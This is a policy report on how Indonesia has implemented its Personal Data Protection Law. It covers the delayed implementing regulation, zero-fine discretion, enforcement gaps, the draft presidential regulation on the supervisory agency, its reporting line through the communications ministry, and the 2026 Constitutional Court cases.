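Djafar's next known remark on data protection, in July 2025, was about transfers abroad. On 22 July the White House announced a trade framework under which Indonesia would recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately. Djafar, by then director of public policy at Raksha Initiatives, compared this with the European Union's "safe harbor" debate of the 2000s, according to PPC Land's *Indonesia agrees to US data transfer framework in historic trade deal* (2025). Safe Harbor let American companies receive Europeans' data if they promised to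 follow certain privacy principles.

On the day of the announcement, an inter-ministerial committee was still discussing the presidential regulation, and the implementing regulation was still a draft. The EU's highest court annulled Safe Harbor in 2015 in a case that began with one person's complaint to the Irish supervisory authority. An Indonesian who objected to the American deal had no such authority to complain to, though Djafar's quoted remark does not make this connection. Assessing such transfers is also the agency's job, so the government was promising the result of an assessment before there was an agency to carry it out.

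The deal gave the government a new reason to hurry. The digital policy specialist Bhredipta Socarana said it met a demand for certainty about data flows, and PPC Land wrote that Indonesia would have to finish the implementing rules and set up the authority.

### The implementing regulation

The ministry circulated a draft of the implementing regulation for public comment on 31 August 2023, according to PwC (2025). Greenleaf and Rahman, in *Indonesian constitutional cases challenge PDP Law*, give the date as 31 August 2025. The earlier date fits better, because officials were already going through the text with other ministries in the spring of 2025.

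Alexander Sabar, the ministry's director general for digital space supervision, described that work on 9 May 2025. VOI's *PP Derivatives Of The PDP Law And Its Institutions* (2025) quotes Sabar as saying that the ministries got through up to five articles a week and hoped to finish that year. The final regulation has at least 185 articles, which would take 37 weeks at that pace. If the ministries had started on the day Sabar spoke, they would have finished in late January 2026. The target was therefore realistic only if they were already well into the text and nobody reopened what they had agreed.

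The government missed its target date by about eight months. It had issued Government Regulation No. 33 of 2026 by 1 September 2026, when Untari (2026), in *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan*, explained the regulation's fines and complaints procedure. After the compliance deadline in October 2024, companies and ministries had to comply for nearly two years without the detailed rules that Djafar had wanted them to have in advance.

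On 30 July 2025 the Constitutional Court widened the requirement to appoint a data protection officer, the person who monitors compliance inside an organisation. Article 53 of the PDP Law lists three kinds of processing that call for an officer. The law had joined them with "and", so an organisation could argue that it needed an officer only if it did all three. The court changed this to "and/or", reasoning, according to PwC's summary, that each activity is risky in itself. One of the three is processing for public services, so the ruling affects many ministries and local governments. It is the agency's job to check whether they have appointed officers.

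By September 2026 the implementing government regulation had arrived but there was still no agency, although some observers had expected the regulation to end the deadlock. *Kebuntuan Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi dan Implikasinya terhadap Efektivitas UU PDP* (2026), an article in an Indonesian social science journal, attributes the deadlock to the lack of a government regulation on the agency's structure, working methods and funding, but this confuses the two instruments. Juwita (2026) reported in September, in *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows*, that businesses had the clarity they had long asked for, but enforcement had to wait for the President to approve the authority.

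### Fines that can be zero

Article 185 of the new regulation, on administrative fines, repeats the PDP Law's ceiling of two per cent of annual revenue and allows a fine of zero. This is consistent with the law, which sets no minimum.

A small clinic that promptly reports and repairs its own mistake may deserve a formal finding without a fine. The same discretion is more of a problem when the offender is a ministry. The agency can fine a company with revenue of 500 billion rupiah up to 10 billion, or two per cent. A ministry's maximum depends on what "annual receipts" means. If the term covers only the fees a ministry collects, and it collects none, the maximum fine is zero. If it also covers money from the state budget, the maximum could be enormous.

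An agency that did not want to settle this question could set the fine at zero. That would be lawful and perhaps reasonable in some cases, since a large fine would take money from a public service. But outsiders would struggle to tell such a decision from a favour to a minister, so this discretion makes the head's security of tenure more important. The budget cut that Djafar had in mind in 2022 would still require amending the statute.

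### Enforcement without an agency

Police and prosecutors can pursue unlawful disclosure of personal data without the agency. The journalist Markus Erasmus Tengajo, who heads a news site's bureau in East Nusa Tenggara, told the Constitutional Court on 22 October 2025 that police in West Manggarai had detained him for ten days over an alleged disclosure. The court's *Journalist Named Suspect for Allegedly Disclosing Personal Data* (2025) records his testimony, which he gave for petitioners challenging the offence, so it is one side's account of the case. An agency would not necessarily have prevented the arrest, because the offence would still exist.

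The case still shows that police could hold a reporter under the law in its first years, while a ministry that left a database open faced no criminal charge as an institution and no administrative sanction, because there was no agency to impose one.

People can also sue for compensation themselves under Article 12 of the PDP Law. Djafar explained in 2021 why this is difficult without an investigator who can trace the leak, and the new regulation does not provide one.

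ABNR's *The Data Deal* (2025) describes the communications ministry as the interim overseer while the implementing regulation was pending. Article 75 of the PDP Law provides a legal basis for this by keeping older data protection rules in force where they do not conflict with the law. But those rules let the ministry do little more than issue written reprimands, a limit it had complained about in 2021. AP Law Solution (2025), an Indonesian law firm, concluded that nobody could apply the PDP Law's own sanctions until the agency existed.

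From October 2024, a company that lost its customers' data had to notify both those customers and the data protection agency, which did not exist. When a breach occurred at another ministry, or at the communications ministry's own data centre, the executive was supervising itself. The House had spent 2021 trying to prevent that arrangement, but the delay brought it about without anyone having to argue for it again.

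### The presidential regulation

The ministry made promises about the agency well before the paperwork was ready. On 26 January 2024 Semuel Pangerapan, the director general who had argued the ministry's case before the House in 2021, said the agency would be formed by the middle of the year and running by October. VOI's *Kominfo Says PDP Institutions Will Be Formed In Mid-2024* (2024) also says it will be "an independent institution", a phrase Pangerapan's minister had asked reporters in September 2022 not to use. The ministry later moved the target to the third quarter. According to VOI's *Formation Of The Supervisory Agency For The Personal Data Protection Law*, Teguh Arifiyadi, another ministry official, said the draft presidential regulation was complete and described the decision to form the agency as a prerogative.

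Sabar gave the House's Commission I a fuller chronology on 4 February 2026, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026). The ministry prepared the draft between late 2022 and 2024, then passed it to the Ministry of Administrative and Bureaucratic Reform, which is responsible for the structure of state bodies. That ministry asked the President for an *izin prakarsa*, or permission to initiate the regulation, which President Prabowo Subianto granted on 4 March 2025. An inter-ministerial committee led by the same ministry discussed the draft from March to September. In October the Ministry of Law began harmonisation, the check that a draft agrees with other legislation, and had not finished when Sabar spoke.

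This makes the promises of 2024 look worse than ordinary optimism. The communications ministry had finished writing the "complete" draft, but the government had not yet obtained permission to initiate the regulation, and the other ministries had not yet reviewed the draft in committee. The draft eventually took 20 months to go from permission to submission. At that pace, even if the President had given permission on the day of Pangerapan's announcement, the text would not have reached him until September 2025, whereas Pangerapan had allowed about five months.

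The change of government explains some of the lost time. Prabowo succeeded Joko Widodo on 20 October 2024, three days after the compliance deadline, and granted permission for the draft within five months of taking office. Meutya Hafid, who had announced the compromise on the bill as chair of Commission I in July 2022, became the minister in charge of the draft. It is less clear why the previous government, which had negotiated Article 58 and insisted on leaving the agency's design to the President, spent two years on a text without bringing it to the stage of presidential permission. It did so despite pressure from the House, which was already urging it to form the agency in June 2023, according to The Jakarta Post's *House pushes govt to form data protection agency* (2023).

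In February 2026 the ministry aimed to finish within the year, as ANTARA's *Indonesia to establish independent personal data protection agency* reported from the same meeting. On 21 July the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, told a US-ASEAN Business Council dinner that the drafting was in its closing stages. PPC Land's *Indonesia's data law faces court test* (2026) reported that the target was then about two months away. On 29 October, after that target had passed, the Center for Indonesian Policy Studies (CIPS), a Jakarta think tank, urged the government to get an independent authority working at once, as Prayoga (2026) reported in *CIPS Desak Pemerintah Operasikan Otoritas Pengawas Pelindungan Data Pribadi*. Six days later Muchtarul Huda, a director at the communications ministry, told ANTARA that the draft was final and had gone to the President through the State Secretariat.

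### Independent, but reporting through the ministry

Nezar had also given an assurance that the agency would "operate independently, with its own structure", but all its reports would go to the President through the communications ministry, according to RRI's *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation* (2026). MLex's *Indonesia finalizing plans for independent data-protection authority* (2026) also describes the planned agency as independent of the ministry but reporting through it.

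The assurance is worth something. Since 2022 the government has moved from refusing the word "independent" to using it in front of foreign investors, and an agency with its own structure would be better placed than the directorate general that Pangerapan proposed in 2021. If the ministry merely forwards an annual report, the arrangement does little harm, because the agency can publish its own findings and a minister could not keep one secret just by withholding the report.

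It still removes the main advantage that Irine Yusiana Roba saw in an agency answering to the President, which was direct access when a minister obstructed an inquiry. If the communications ministry refused to let investigators into its data centre, the agency's complaint to the President would have to go through that same ministry. Even with a scrupulous minister, the ministry would learn of the complaint before the President did and could send its own version along with it.

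Djafar's doubts in 2022 were about an agency with the same rank as the ministries. An agency that reports through a ministry may rank below it. As far as is known, Djafar has not commented on the reporting line, so this inference is the report's own.

The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners described the draft in a client update of 11 March 2026, cited here as AHP (2026) and also published as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates*. Under that version, the President appoints the agency's head, who has three deputies. The ministry serves as the reporting channel, and the draft provides for staffing the agency during the transition.

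The House's 2021 draft had provided for a board instead of a single head. A single head can decide faster than a board, and the public knows whom to blame. But a President who wants a different outcome has only one person to persuade or replace, and no colleagues can outvote a head who gives in. The House's draft also left the formal appointment to the President, so presidential appointment is not a fatal flaw in itself. More depends on the rules for selection and dismissal, and on whether the agency's money, like its reports, goes through the ministry. None of this is settled until the President signs a text.

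### The cases of 2026

Three petitions concerning the law reached the Constitutional Court in 2026 while the draft was moving between ministries. The first, No. 153/PUU-XXIV/2026, asked for a two-year limit on creating the agency and failed on 17 June because its requests were unclear. Success might not have helped, because the two years would have run from the judgment, giving the government until June 2028, well past the ministry's own target of 2026. A constitutional deadline is harder to ignore than a ministry's target, but a government that wanted to postpone the agency could have cited the ruling as permission to wait.

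Eight days later the court held a preliminary hearing in No. 221/PUU-XXIV/2026, brought by five citizens against Article 58(2), the paragraph that gives the work to an agency. They argued that this mandate had still not been carried out and that the agency's absence caused them constitutional harm, according to the press release from Indonesia's Constitutional Court (2026). The court tests the wording of statutes against the constitution, but the petitioners were complaining that the President had not done what the wording requires. To succeed, they have to show that the paragraph itself is defective, for instance because it sets no date or does not protect the agency from interference.

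The law was under review again, in case No. 236/PUU-XXIV/2026, when Nezar spoke to the American businesses in July. If the court read a requirement of independence into Article 58, its ruling would matter even after the President had signed the regulation, because a presidential regulation must comply with the statute as the court interprets it. The reporting line through the ministry would then be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

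### The transitional task force

With the draft on its way to the President, the communications ministry prepared a special task force for handing over its tasks to the new agency. Huda told ANTARA that the task force would make sure the transition went smoothly. According to Harian Jogja, it is also meant to keep supervising personal data incidents during the handover.

Some such arrangement is necessary because a new agency will have no case files, no forensic laboratory and perhaps no office on its first day, and data leaks will continue in the meantime. The ministry has handled complaints for years and is the obvious source of staff who can start immediately. But if the task force decides which open cases to hand over, and its members become the first investigators, the agency will begin with the ministry's view of what deserves attention and may keep it. Publishing a list of the transferred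 cases and setting a fixed end date for secondments would reduce this risk with little effort.

The task force does not have the agency's powers. Until the President signs the regulation and appoints a head, the task force can follow up incidents as the ministry always has, but it cannot impose the fines in Article 185. As of 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the ministry's end-of-year target for finishing, there appears to have been no report of a signature since Huda's statement.
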